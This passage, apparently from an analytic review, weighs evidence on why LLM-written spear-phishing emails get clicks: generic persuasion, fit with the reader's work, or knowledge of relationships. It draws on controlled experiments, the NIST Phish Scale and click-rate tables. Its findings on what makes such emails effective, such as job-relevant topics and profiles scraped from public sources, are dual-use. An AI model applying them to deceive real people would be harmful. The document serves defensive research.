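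The results from 2026 are still mixed. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people short donation appeals and let them give away part of a ten-cent bonus. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals and people wrote the rest. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, appeals tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 participants, tailored appeals raised 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic ones 11.1%. GPT-4.5's appeals raised more than human-written ones in both experiments (14.2% of the bonus against 12.7%, then 13.3% against 10.5%), and its advantage in donations did not depend significantly on whether the appeals were tailored. So an LLM's writing skill can help without any information about the reader, as the generic view requires.

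*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) likewise reports mixed findings. Some tailored messages do better than generic ones, but several large studies find that tailoring adds little to a strong generic prompt. The average gain from tailoring political arguments seems to be real but small.

This may not carry over to phishing. Political persuasion tries to change someone's opinion, and readers generally know that. A phishing email has to pass as a genuine message from a particular sender. It also calls for different personal data. Knowing that Ines is 45 and votes for the left might help a little in an argument about taxes, but it wouldn't help an attacker imitate the person who approves her payments. None of these experiments gave the LLM the kind of information that matters on the relationship view.

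### The extra clicks

Suppose a company sends a generic test email to 500 employees and 50 click. Another 500 employees, chosen at random, get individually tailored emails, and 80 click. Generic cues were enough for the first 50 and would probably have been enough for about 50 of the 80, but they don't yet account for the other 30.

The main weakness in arguing from the success of generic phishing is the lack of a comparison with tailored emails. The attacks in the study by Ho and colleagues show that generic text sent from a real account can get results. They don't show what a tailored email would have achieved, so they can't explain why one might achieve more.

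A defender of the generic view can reply that the tailored emails may have been better in other ways. An LLM given a full profile has more material, so it may write a more specific and confident email. The extra clicks would then come from better writing, although the profile made that writing possible.

The other reply is that personal details are themselves generic cues. They make the email look legitimate, and almost any plausible details would do the same. If so, wrong details should work as well as right ones when nobody checks them.

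Caffier and colleagues gave each participant some appeals written for a different kind of person. A young, left-leaning, non-religious woman might see one meant for an older, religious, right-leaning man. In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's mismatched appeals at 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 4.94 for its generic appeals and 4.93 for its correctly tailored ones. In both experiments, correct tailoring didn't raise ratings above those for generic appeals, but mismatched tailoring lowered them somewhat.

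So people do react to the content of tailoring, at least when it fits them badly. But a non-religious reader can dislike a religious appeal without checking any facts, while Ines would have to know how her office works to notice that an email names the wrong manager. The scrambled emails in Indiana are closer to Ines's case, and they worked less well than an ordinary message from a friend. If the mixed-up roles were the reason, some students did check, though most of those who would have trusted a friend's email trusted the scrambled one too.

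Few studies of LLM persuasion could settle whether AI-written spear-phishing works by modelling relationships or by generic persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalization, and noted that researchers almost always measure outcomes, such as attitude change or compliance, but not the psychological processes behind them.

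## The case for fit with the reader's work and interests

Ines handles supplier invoices all day, so an email about a supplier invoice looks ordinary to her. On the third view, a spear-phishing email works mostly because it looks ordinary in this way. The attacker has to know what Ines does for a living or at weekends, and choose a topic and a request that would normally turn up in her inbox. The attacker doesn't need to know about Tomasz or anyone else she deals with.

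On the generic view, readers are roughly interchangeable, so an email that works on Ines should work about as well on a chemist in the water-testing lab. If fit is what matters, an invoice email should do well among payments clerks and badly among chemists, however urgent it sounds. Replacing Tomasz's name with an unrelated manager's should hardly matter as long as the email is still about invoices, whereas on the relationship view it should matter.

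Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019), in *A Phish Scale*, draw on earlier research on four and a half years of phishing exercises at NIST to explain why fit might have this effect. Employees whose work didn't match an email's story tended to notice what was suspicious about it, while those whose work did match tended to notice the convincing parts and discount or ignore the rest. This could explain Heiding, Schneier and colleagues' finding that the same cue put one person off and drew another in.

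Fit with a reader's work can't be sharply separated from relationship modelling, because a job consists partly of relationships. A payments clerk gets requests from suppliers and approvals from a manager, so anyone who knows that Ines is a payments clerk knows roughly what kinds of people write to her. It seems best to count this as fit, since it is true of any payments clerk. But knowing that Tomasz approves her payments is knowledge of a relationship.

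### Premise alignment

Premise alignment, one half of the NIST Phish Scale, is the closest thing to a standard measure of contextual fit. Organizations that send test phishing emails to their staff can use the scale to judge how hard each email is to detect. The scale's other half is a count of cues, such as spelling mistakes, disguised links, threats and offers that are too good to be true. Up to 8 cues counts as "few", 9 to 14 as "some", and 15 or more as "many".

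To score premise alignment, Dawkins and Jacobs ask someone who knows the recipients' work to give the email 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points on each of five elements:

1. how closely it mimics a workplace process
2. how relevant it is to the recipients' work
3. how well it matches current events, inside or outside the workplace
4. how much recipients would worry about the consequences of not clicking
5. how much training or warning they have had about this kind of email

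The rating is the sum of the first four scores minus the fifth, so it ranges from −8 to 32. A rating of 10 or below is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or above is strong.

Suppose an invoice email goes to the payments team at the water company. It might score 8 + 8 + 2 + 4 − 4 = 18, just enough for strong alignment. In the laboratory, the same email might score 2 + 0 + 2 + 4 − 4 = 4, which is weak. Because a rating applies to one email and one group of readers, the scale is awkward to use when a company sends the same test to everybody. This problem also appears on a NIST slide.

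Premise alignment also measures things other than fit, though. The fourth element is close to a generic pressure cue, since almost anyone might worry about ignoring a warning of a data leak. The second element involves relationships, because Dawkins and Jacobs score an email higher if it seems to come from an executive the recipients know. They also count posing as a colleague or supervisor as a cue, and more cues are supposed to make an email easier to detect. Putting the boss's name on an email would therefore raise its difficulty rating through premise alignment and lower it through the cue count.

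### How well the scale predicts clicks

Steves and colleagues applied an early version of the scale to seven phishing exercises at NIST. The Valentine's card and the security-token warning each went to about 5,000 people. The other emails each went to 64 to 73 people in one unit. The click rates are shares of emails sent.

| Topic of the email | Premise alignment | Cues | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
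| Safety notice in the name of NIST's director | High | 7 | 49.3% |
| Warning about visits to banned websites | High | 14 | 43.8% |
| Unpaid invoice | High | 8 | 20.5% |
| New voicemail | Medium | 11 | 11.6% |
| Order confirmation | Medium | 18 | 9.1% |
| Security-token warning | Medium | 12 | 8.7% |
| Valentine's card | Low | 13 | 11.0% |

All three high-alignment emails drew higher click rates than any of the others. (Steves and colleagues give inconsistent group sizes for the top two, so their exact rates are uncertain.) However, one of the top two also used the director's authority, and the other threatened disciplinary action. The invoice email, which comes closest to pure job fit, drew less than half as many clicks as either of them. It was a very close match for only about a third of the unit, so the click rate among people who handle invoices could have been much higher than the overall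 20.5%.

The results of the two largest exercises contradict the scale. The Valentine's card had low alignment but still got a higher click rate than the security-token warning, by a margin too large to be chance with samples of this size. The seven exercises are also not a proper test of the scale, because Steves and colleagues used the same click rates to decide how many cues should count as few, some or many.

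*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a much larger test at a US financial technology company. Each of 12,511 employees received one of 19 test emails, which the company's security staff had rated with the scale. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

Clicks roughly doubled from the easiest emails to the hardest, but difficulty explained only about 0.7% of the variation in who clicked. Rozema and Davis attribute this to how rarely anyone clicks. The scale is useful for comparing emails, but it hardly helps predict whether a particular person will click.

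The bigger problem for the fit view is that the hard emails had both high alignment and few cues, while the easy ones had low alignment and many cues. The extra clicks on the hard emails could have come from better fit, fewer cues, or both.

Rozema and Davis also question whether the scale still suits AI-written phishing, which lacks traditional flaws such as poor grammar. If nearly all such emails have few cues, their ratings would depend mainly on alignment. The scale would then separate them only coarsely, because it rates an email with few cues "very difficult" whether its alignment is medium or strong.

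### Jobs compared with hobbies

A message can fit someone's job or their other interests, and one kind of fit may be more useful to an attacker than the other. *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using text messages. Each of 25 participants saw 12 messages written for them, half by GPT-4 and half by students. The messages concerned the participant's job, a hobby, or a possession they had posted about on social media. Participants ranked the messages from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they would have clicked.

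Click intention was 38% for messages about jobs, 19% for hobbies and 17% for social media posts. The odds of intending to click were about 2.6 times as high for jobs as for hobbies (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Whether GPT-4 or the students wrote the message made less difference (28.0% versus 21.3%, not statistically significant).

This is some evidence against the idea that almost any personal detail will do, because the hobbies and possessions were just as personal as the jobs. It mostly supports the fit view's claim about work, not its claim about interests. The job messages may also have had advantages besides fit. A warning about a university account is alarming as well as relevant, and one participant said they would click on one because they would want to fix the problem right away.

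In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 25 participants said that personal relevance made a message more convincing. Only eight mentioned urgent wording, and six of those said it made them less likely to click, the opposite of what we would expect if the messages worked by generic persuasion. Several participants said that their employer would never contact them by text, so fit also depended on the channel.

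The sender still mattered. Seventeen participants said something about the sender made them suspicious, and a few rejected messages that named colleagues who don't exist. These are all stated intentions and reasons from people who knew they were looking at simulated phishing.

### Emails that look personal

For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) randomly chose 200 public Instagram profiles, collected 3,268 posts, and had five LLMs write 17,916 emails based on them. They did not send any of the emails.

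The models needed very little material. New information levelled off after about the fifth post, although new names of people and organizations kept appearing, and Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 10 to 15 posts. A profile typically contained eight or nine named entities, such as people, places and organizations, while an email contained between 17 and 50. Only one or two details in each email, such as a hobby or a recent trip, came from the user's posts, and the models invented most of the others. If the fit view is right, one well-chosen topic may be enough to make an email convincing even when most of its details are invented.

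The researchers recruited 70 raters online and showed one group LLM-written emails and the other real phishing emails reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. On a suspiciousness scale from 1 to 5, the LLM-written emails scored 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44.

The real emails were cruder in many ways, so personalization alone can't explain this gap. LLM judges found personalization in 8.6% of the real emails and in 75% to 92% of the LLM-written ones, depending on the model. They found natural language in 51% of the real emails and nearly all of the LLM-written ones. They found a credible sender in 15.4% of the real emails and 57% to 88% of the LLM-written ones. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues argue that the LLM-written emails' advantage came mainly from the social media context, because the gaps in writing quality were smaller. But the gap in natural language was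 about 49 percentage points, larger than the gap in sender credibility for some of the models.

Comparing the LLM-written emails with one another avoids this problem. Across 35 of them, emails rated as more personalized drew less suspicion (Spearman's rho −0.49), as did those whose senders were rated as more credible (−0.44). Rho runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent relationship, so these are moderate correlations.

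These results are only correlations between ratings. The same people judged how personal an email was and how suspicious it was, and someone who trusts an email may rate everything about it more favourably. The kind of attack also varied, and the emails rated most suspicious were mostly scares, romantic approaches and offers of a reward for information, which may put people off whether or not they are personalized.

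The raters were also not the targets, so they could see that an email mentioned jazz, but not whether its intended reader liked jazz. The ratings therefore show that emails seem less suspicious when they *look* tailored, which fits the idea that personal details work as generic cues at least as well as it fits the third view. The raters even found genuine office emails from Enron slightly more suspicious (3.11) than the LLM-written phishing, perhaps because those emails concerned somebody else's work.

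Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues treated relationships and interests as separate kinds of context, but they did not compare how well the two worked.

### Right and wrong topics

Maroni's *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, has the advantage of measuring real clicks by the actual targets. Maroni built a system of LLM agents that started from an email address, looked for the person's social media profiles, and chose a topic from what it found. Eight of the 28 students who received the resulting emails clicked (28.6%). Another 28 were all sent the same generic email, and one clicked (3.6% of emails sent, with one undelivered).

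The groups weren't equivalent. People in the first were volunteers recruited through cybersecurity and machine learning courses, and they knew they might receive something from the study. The second group came from a list supplied by the university's IT department and got its email about three weeks later.

Maroni then divided the first group by what the agents had got right, and concluded that the correct name was essential for credibility and that a relevant topic was decisive for clicks. The evidence about names is weak. Eight of the 23 people addressed by the right name clicked, and none of the five addressed by the wrong name did. If the name made no difference, chance alone would still leave those five without a click about one time in six.

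The result for topics is firmer. Seven of the 14 people who got a relevant topic clicked, compared with one of the 14 who got an irrelevant or generic one. If relevance made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time.

However, Maroni did not assign the topics at random. The agents were more likely to find a good topic for someone with a visible online presence, and such people may click more for other reasons. When the agents picked the wrong person's profile, they could get both the name and the topic wrong, so the two results may partly reflect the same mistakes.

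Three people replied to the personalized emails, two of them to point out a wrong name or a wrong interest. This is weak evidence that people do check personal details.

### A stranger with the right topic

An attacker could send Ines two emails about the same supplier invoice, one in Tomasz's name and one in the name of someone she has never heard of in the supplier's accounts office. If fit with her work matters most, she should be about equally likely to click on either. On the relationship view, she should be clearly more likely to click on the one from Tomasz. On the generic view, an equally fluent and urgent email about a parcel should work about as well as either.

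In the Indiana experiment, far more students gave up their passwords to a friend than to a stranger. This doesn't settle the question, because the message had no topic that could fit the reader, and a stranger with a good reason to write might have done much better. Francia and colleagues likewise observe in their 2026 study of workplace emails that an unfamiliar sender may seem plausible when the role and the request fit.

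The prediction is most likely to hold for clicks. When an email asks Ines to change a supplier's bank details, whether the request looks routine depends largely on who is asking, so the fit view and the relationship view predict nearly the same thing.

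## What equal click rates for AI and human experts show

Suppose two fraudsters each email 100 payments clerks, and each gets 54 clicks. The first found out which manager approves each clerk's payments and wrote in that manager's name. The second knew only that the recipients were payments clerks and sent them all the same supplier invoice. The click rates are identical, but the first fraudster's emails worked by using the clerks' relationships with their managers, and the second's worked because an invoice suited the clerks' job.

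Equal click rates also don't show that an LLM sizes up its target much as a skilled fraudster would. In probably the best-known result in this field, Heiding and colleagues found that AI-written emails drew about as many clicks as emails by human experts. To support the claim that the LLM and the experts work the same way, researchers would have to remove the same ingredient, such as the manager's name, from both sets of emails and find that both lost about the same number of clicks. None of the three experiments below did this.

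### When the human email still won

In 2023, human experts were still well ahead of AI in click rates. In *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent 112 volunteers one of four emails, all offering a Starbucks gift card.

| Email | Click rate (of emails sent) | Click rate (active participants only) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email (control) | 19% | 28% |
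| Written by GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Written by hand with the V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| Written by GPT-4 with the V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

The second column leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered a follow-up survey, on the assumption that they rarely checked their email. This biases the figures upwards, because only people who didn't click could be left out. For the combined email, the rate rises from 43% to 81% because nearly half of the group was excluded.

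The hand-written email beat GPT-4's by at least 35 percentage points, but it also had a logo, the recipient's name and the name of their university. GPT-4's email didn't mention the university. Any of these details could have produced some of the gap, and none of them concerns who the recipient knows. The volunteers had signed up for a study that promised them a gift card, so an email offering one suited them unusually well, whoever wrote it.

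The later experiment's equal click rates are weak evidence that LLMs have caught up with human experts since this one. Between the two experiments, the AI's rate rose from 30–44% to 54%, but the experts' rate fell from 69–79% to 54%, presumably not because they got worse at phishing. The experiments used different emails with different offers, so the change in rates is little help in measuring how much the models improved. Equal rates aren't a general rule either, since a human writer did better than the model in another field experiment.

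### One expert email against 26 tailored ones

In the 2026 paper, Heiding and colleagues randomly assigned 101 volunteers to four groups. The counts below follow from the published percentages, and the last column gives a rough 95% confidence interval for each click rate.

| Group | Clicked | Click rate (of emails sent) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam email (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
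| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Automated AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The "human experts" were the researchers themselves, who sent the same email to everyone in the human-expert group. It appeared to come from a respected researcher at a top university and offered a place on a cross-disciplinary research project, with a deadline and limited places. Apart from the recipient's name, the only information it used about the recipients was that they all studied or worked at universities.

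The AI emails were all different. An agent built on GPT-4o researched each person and compiled a profile, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write an email. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and sufficient, while 4% described the wrong person. A profile could cover recent projects, specific interests and collaborators. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, includes a shortened sample profile whose section on colleagues names someone the target had worked with. Claude could therefore have copied a relationship from the profile, so the success of such an email would not show that Claude had worked anything out.

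The 26 individually researched emails did no better than one email with a space for the recipient's name. The relationship view would lead us to expect the researched emails to do better. The result is roughly what the fit view predicts, because a research project suits almost any student or researcher. The generic view can also explain it, since the expert email relied on authority and scarcity, and the instructions for the AI emails included Cialdini's principles and the V-Triad.

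However, the experiment was much too small to rule out a benefit from the richer profiles. The confidence interval for the difference between the AI and expert groups runs from about 26 percentage points in the experts' favour to about 26 in the AI's. Suppose the profiles raised the click rate from 54% to 64%, which would matter a great deal to an attacker. With 25 people in each group, the experiment would have had only about a one in nine chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to four in five would have required around 375 people per group. Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size assuming a large effect, and the sample was large enough to detect the difference between the AI emails and the spam.

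A bigger sample would still have left several explanations open, because the two sets of emails differed in much more than the depth of the profile. They had different writers and could have different topics, offers and apparent senders. The profiles might have raised the AI emails' click rate by 15 points while a more attractive offer raised the experts' rate by 15 points, making the two rates equal. Even if the AI emails had got more clicks, the cause could have been the projects and interests in the profiles rather than the collaborators. Heiding and colleagues don't report how many emails named a collaborator, or whether those emails got more clicks.

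A formatting error may also have raised the experts' click rate. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link ran on over the remaining 25 words of the text, filling several lines. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended (38%). With so few people, the difference could well be due to chance. But if the error did help, perhaps by making the link harder to miss, then the AI emails would have done better than correctly formatted expert emails, rather than equally well.

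Human help made no visible difference to how many people clicked in the AI emails. In the group with human help, the researchers edited the text of 48% of the emails, mostly by changing a word or two, and corrected the underlying research for 8%. Fourteen people clicked in each of the two AI groups, and the rates differ only because one group had an extra member.

Heiding and colleagues argue that the expert email did well because everyone in the group belonged to a university, and that it would probably fail in a company with a more varied staff. This seems right, so the experiment suited the single email unusually well. In a mixed workforce, individually written emails might get more clicks, but they could do so just by offering each person a suitable topic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also from 2024, and a current model might make better use of the same profiles.

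### What the recipients said

The researchers asked people why they had or hadn't clicked. In both AI groups, about 40% of responses mentioned personalization as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. One person wrote that the email included relevant information about their research.

If personalization won over twice as many people, the AI emails should have got more clicks than the experts' emails, so this may not favour the richer profiles as much as it seems to. The AI emails may have been less persuasive in other ways, which cancelled out the gain from personalization. Or people who would have clicked anyway may have mentioned whatever stood out most, which in the AI emails was the personal detail. The groups also had only about 25 people each, so the gap between 20% and 40% is about five people.

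The answers give even less evidence about relationships. Heiding and colleagues sorted them into five kinds of reason: the email's presentation, call to action, reasoning, personalization and sender. A comment about a familiar collaborator could have gone under any of the last three. The researchers agreed on the categories through discussion, guided by the V-Triad and Cialdini's principles, and did not have several people classify the answers independently. They acknowledge that they may have missed patterns those frameworks don't predict.

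The sender was the most common reason for suspicion, because the emails came from web domains that the researchers had bought for the experiment. This put the relationship view at a disadvantage, because in the Indiana experiment, using a friend's name as the sender made emails far more effective. Even when an AI email mentioned a real collaborator, it came from an address that neither the collaborator nor the recipient had used.

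### Two writers and the same supervisor

The sender's address was not a problem in a much larger experiment on lateral phishing, because all of the emails seemed to come from inside the recipients' own university. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) worked with the security team of a large public university, which sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees, including student workers.

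GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails. In the first, a supervisor asked the recipient to enter information about professional development. The second, from a university address, invited people to reserve glasses for a solar eclipse. In the third, an employee whom the recipient didn't know offered them remote work. Both writers got the same short instructions to write a generic email with some urgency. The researchers then slightly edited the human's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalization, while keeping the human's style.

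Each employee got one of the six emails. The percentages below are shares of emails sent. The emails bypassed the university's filters, so shares of emails delivered should be the same.

| Email | Writer | Recipients | Opened | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Human | 1,541 | 62.0% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Supervisor | GPT-4 | 1,490 | 61.7% | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse | Human | 1,591 | 36.1% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
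| Eclipse | GPT-4 | 1,479 | 40.4% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | Human | 1,520 | 54.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Job offer | GPT-4 | 1,508 | 47.4% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| All | Human | 4,652 | 50.7% | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| All | GPT-4 | 4,477 | 49.8% | 12.2% | 5.4% |

For the supervisor email, the evidence for equal click rates is solid. The two rates differ by a third of a percentage point, with a margin of error of about three points. Bethany and colleagues write that LLM emails can exploit the trust and power dynamics within an organization, and in a sense these emails did.

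But GPT-4 did not need to know anything about those dynamics. It wrote a template for a message from a supervisor to a member of staff, without knowing who either of them was. The university's own system then filled in the names, matching each employee with their real supervisor. In Ines's case, GPT-4 would write a message from "a manager", and the water company's personnel database would add that the manager is Tomasz. The human writer didn't know who reported to whom either. The result could have been the same even if GPT-4 had no grasp of relationships.

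The editing narrowed the comparison further. A writer who understood office relationships might choose a better sender, a more plausible request or a more suitable level of pressure. But the instructions fixed the sender and the request, and the researchers' edits evened out the level of pressure. The study therefore mostly compared prose style, and GPT-4's was as good as a professional's.

GPT-4's one clear win supports this reading. Its eclipse email got 10.3% of recipients to click, compared with 6.7% for the human's, a statistically significant difference. The email came from a general university address and involved no personal relationship, so GPT-4 must have gained its advantage through wording. This is good evidence for part of the generic view, that an LLM's writing can raise click rates without any information about the reader, but it rests on one pair of emails. Across all three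 scenarios, Bethany and colleagues mark GPT-4's lead in clicks as significant, but the *t*-value they report (1.84) falls just short of the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test.

### Supervisors, eclipse glasses and job offers

The scenario mattered far more than the writer. Across both writers, 21.5% of recipients clicked on the supervisor email, 8.4% on the eclipse email and 4.7% on the job offer. The relative gap was even wider for entering data, with 10.9% doing so after the supervisor email and 1.1% after the job offer.

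This seems to strongly support the idea that relationships matter to readers, regardless of what the model understands. People were much more willing to act on a request from their own supervisor than on one from a stranger in the same organization. The supervisor email was also the most effective at every later step. About 35% of the people who opened it clicked, compared with 22% for the eclipse email and 9% for the job offer.

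The topic changed whenever the sender did. Professional development is an ordinary part of a university job, unlike an unexpected job offer. According to the security team, fake job offers were also the most common phishing attack at the university, which sent staff weekly warnings about current scams, so many recipients had probably seen something like the third email before. To find out what difference the supervisor made, the researchers would also have had to send the same professional development email from a stranger.

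They would also have needed a version from another senior person. Every supervisor email came from the recipient's actual supervisor, so the results can't separate the effect of that relationship from the effect of rank.

Comparing groups of readers avoids some of these problems because the emails stay the same. The recipients included 1,386 employees who supervised someone. Subtracting them from the totals gives the following click rates, again as shares of emails sent.

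| Email | Employees who supervise others | All other employees |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 19.0% | 22.0% |
| Eclipse | 13.7% | 7.5% |
| Job offer | 0.7% | 5.3% |

Supervisors were almost twice as likely as other employees to click on the eclipse email, but only three of the 444 who got the job offer clicked on it. If the emails had worked through cues that affect nearly everyone alike, the two groups should have responded in much the same way. The difference fits the third view quite well, since someone with an established position has little use for casual remote work, while a student worker might want it. Supervisors probably also differ from other staff in age, experience and training, so fit may not fully explain the difference.

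Bethany and colleagues invited all 463 people who had entered data to fill in a questionnaire, and 34 did. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average rating was 4.77 for the statement that the internal address had influenced their decision to trust the email. The averages were 4.51 for confidence in the sender's identity, 4.35 for relevance to their interests, and only 3.43 for urgency.

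The low score for urgency is some evidence against the generic view, but people may not notice pressure or like to admit that it worked on them. Some respondents did say they had been busy and followed the instructions without thinking further. The high score for the internal address doesn't clearly support the relationship view, because a university address shows only that the sender belongs to the same organization, as do thousands of people the recipient has never met.

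In their written answers, some people said they had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier the same day. The email's sender, topic and timing all fit that conversation, although neither GPT-4 nor the human writer knew about it. A researcher who saw only the email and the click might easily have credited the writer with insight into the relationship.

### How 54% became a figure for all AI phishing

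People now cite the 54% click rate from the experiment with 101 volunteers as a fact about AI phishing in general. Microsoft (2025) lists the preprint by Heiding and colleagues among the references of its annual *Digital Defense Report*. In a summary, Microsoft gives a 54% click-through rate for "AI-automated phishing emails" and 12% for "standard attempts", under a heading about threats growing in scale, speed and sophistication.

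PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* repeats Microsoft's figures, and its full headline wrongly makes the comparison with "human ones". The 12% click rate came from an adapted spam email. The email that human experts wrote for the same experiment reached 54%, the same rate as the AI-written one. The ratio of 4.5 therefore compares a careful email with a crude one.

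ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) gives the same two figures from a report by the security company Kaseya, and doesn't mention any experiment. It attributes the difference partly to personalized messages, better grammar and formatting, and references to current events. These reasons are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately, and the expert email did just as well with hardly any personalization.

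Microsoft's reference also repeats the estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when it targets large groups. Heiding and colleagues count 30 minutes of the human expert's time for every email. That would be reasonable if the expert had researched and written to each target individually, but in the experiment the whole group received the same email. The estimate therefore combines the click rate of a mass email with the cost of a tailored one, which makes the human look much less efficient than the experiment suggests.

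A 54% click rate is probably far too high, even as a rough guide to how often AI phishing works in most workplaces. The volunteers had told the researchers their university and field, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The university employees were not warned about a particular email, and 12.2% of them clicked on GPT-4's emails, almost exactly the rate Microsoft gives for "standard attempts".

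## Whether more information about the target brings more clicks

The experiment with 101 volunteers was too small to show whether researching each target brings more clicks. In a far larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (August 2026), Czybik and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students.

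The emails were part of the university's compulsory phishing training. A week before the first one went out, everybody got a message that announced the exercise, linked to training materials, and told them to delete suspicious emails and not to follow links in them. The university also runs such training regularly, so click rates would probably be higher in a workplace where nobody had warned or trained the staff.

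Each person got one of four kinds of email. For the LLM spear-phishing emails, the system searched the web for the person's email address and read the first five results. Small open LLMs, running on the researchers' own hardware, then condensed the results into a profile, picked a sender and wrote the message. A human expert wrote individual spear-phishing emails for another 100 people. The other two kinds were generic. GPT-4o wrote one, an invitation to a survey about the university's internal communications, and a human wrote the other, which asked people to change their password for the university's file-sharing service.

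| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Published click rate | Click rate (of emails delivered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing, LLM | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Spear-phishing, human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Generic, LLM | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Generic, human | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The published rates don't all have the same base. Czybik and colleagues say they calculate rates from emails delivered, but the 10.0% click rate is 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent. These counts come from the detailed table in the researchers' own copy of the paper. The proceedings version has the same headline figures, including a click rate 2.74 times as high for personalized emails as for generic ones.

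That ratio seems to include the human expert's emails. All the spear-phishing emails together got 354 clicks from 3,276 delivered (10.8%), and all the generic ones got 144 from 3,653 (3.9%), a ratio of 2.74. Without the human expert's emails, the ratio is about 2.6. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from a research institute involved in the study, gives 2.4, perhaps by dividing 10.0% by the 4.1% for the human-written generic email.

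### People with nothing online

A bigger problem is that the personalized and generic emails mostly went to different kinds of people. The researchers found public information for 4,010 of the email addresses and none for the other 3,731. An LLM can't personalize an email without information about the recipient, so all the personalized emails went to people with public information, while 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without any.

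Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people about whom public information was available, so this group can be compared directly with the people who got LLM spear-phishing emails.

| Recipients | Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate (of emails delivered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public information | Generic | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |
| Some public information | Generic | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
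| Some public information | Spear-phishing, LLM | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |

Among people with public information, the spear-phishing emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks per email as the generic ones, not 2.7 times. The paper doesn't give this ratio, which is recalculated from the counts in its detailed table. Using emails sent as the base gives 1.9. The generic emails got only 32 clicks, so the ratio is rather uncertain (95% confidence interval about 1.25 to 2.5), but chance is very unlikely to explain all of the difference.

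Personalized emails therefore got about 4.5 extra clicks for every 100 delivered. If personalized and generic emails attract roughly the same people, more than half of those who clicked on a personalized email would probably have clicked on a generic one too.

The advantage of spear-phishing is less certain when the two generic emails are considered separately. Among people with public information, 14 of 283 (4.9%) clicked on the human-written password email and 18 of 264 (6.8%) on the survey email written by GPT-4o. The spear-phishing emails had a clearly higher click rate than the password email. Their click rate was also about 1.5 times that of the survey email, but this difference was just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). According to the paper's abstract, the effect of personalization is consistent whether a human or an LLM wrote the generic email, but the matched groups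 are too small to confirm this.

It isn't clear why people with no public information clicked less on the same generic emails. They may be more careful, or some of the emails that arrived may have gone to accounts that nobody reads. About 17% of the emails to this group failed to arrive, compared with 9% of the generic emails to people with public information.

### One password email and one survey

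Even the matched comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalization, because the topic changed too. The LLM chose a topic for each recipient, usually an academic one such as a conference invitation, a seminar or a research collaboration. The generic emails were about a password and a survey. Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues (2025), in *Different Seas, Different Phishes*, analysed phishing simulations across industries and found that success rates varied substantially with the scenario. A conference invitation with no personal details might have done better than either generic email.

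The password email was also at a disadvantage because Czybik and colleagues modelled it closely on emails from the university's earlier phishing training, so many people had seen something like it before. In 2024, two similar password emails got click rates of 5.3% among scientific staff and 7.0% among other staff, as a share of emails delivered. The researchers suggest that employees may have got better at spotting such emails since then.

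The spear-phishing emails' advantage might also come partly from a story that matched the sender's address. All the emails came from domains outside the university, which is normal for a conference organizer but odd for a message about the university's own file-sharing service or its internal communications. Anyone who checked the address therefore had more reason to distrust the generic emails than the personalized ones.

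The results still count against a strong version of the generic view. The password email gave a security reason and a deadline, but it did only about as well as the survey invitation, which had neither, and much worse than the spear-phishing emails. The spear-phishing emails seem to have put little pressure on people. In a survey of those who clicked, recipients of these emails rated the pressure they felt at 1.79 out of 5 on average, though only 19 of them answered that question.

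### Longer profiles, fewer clicks

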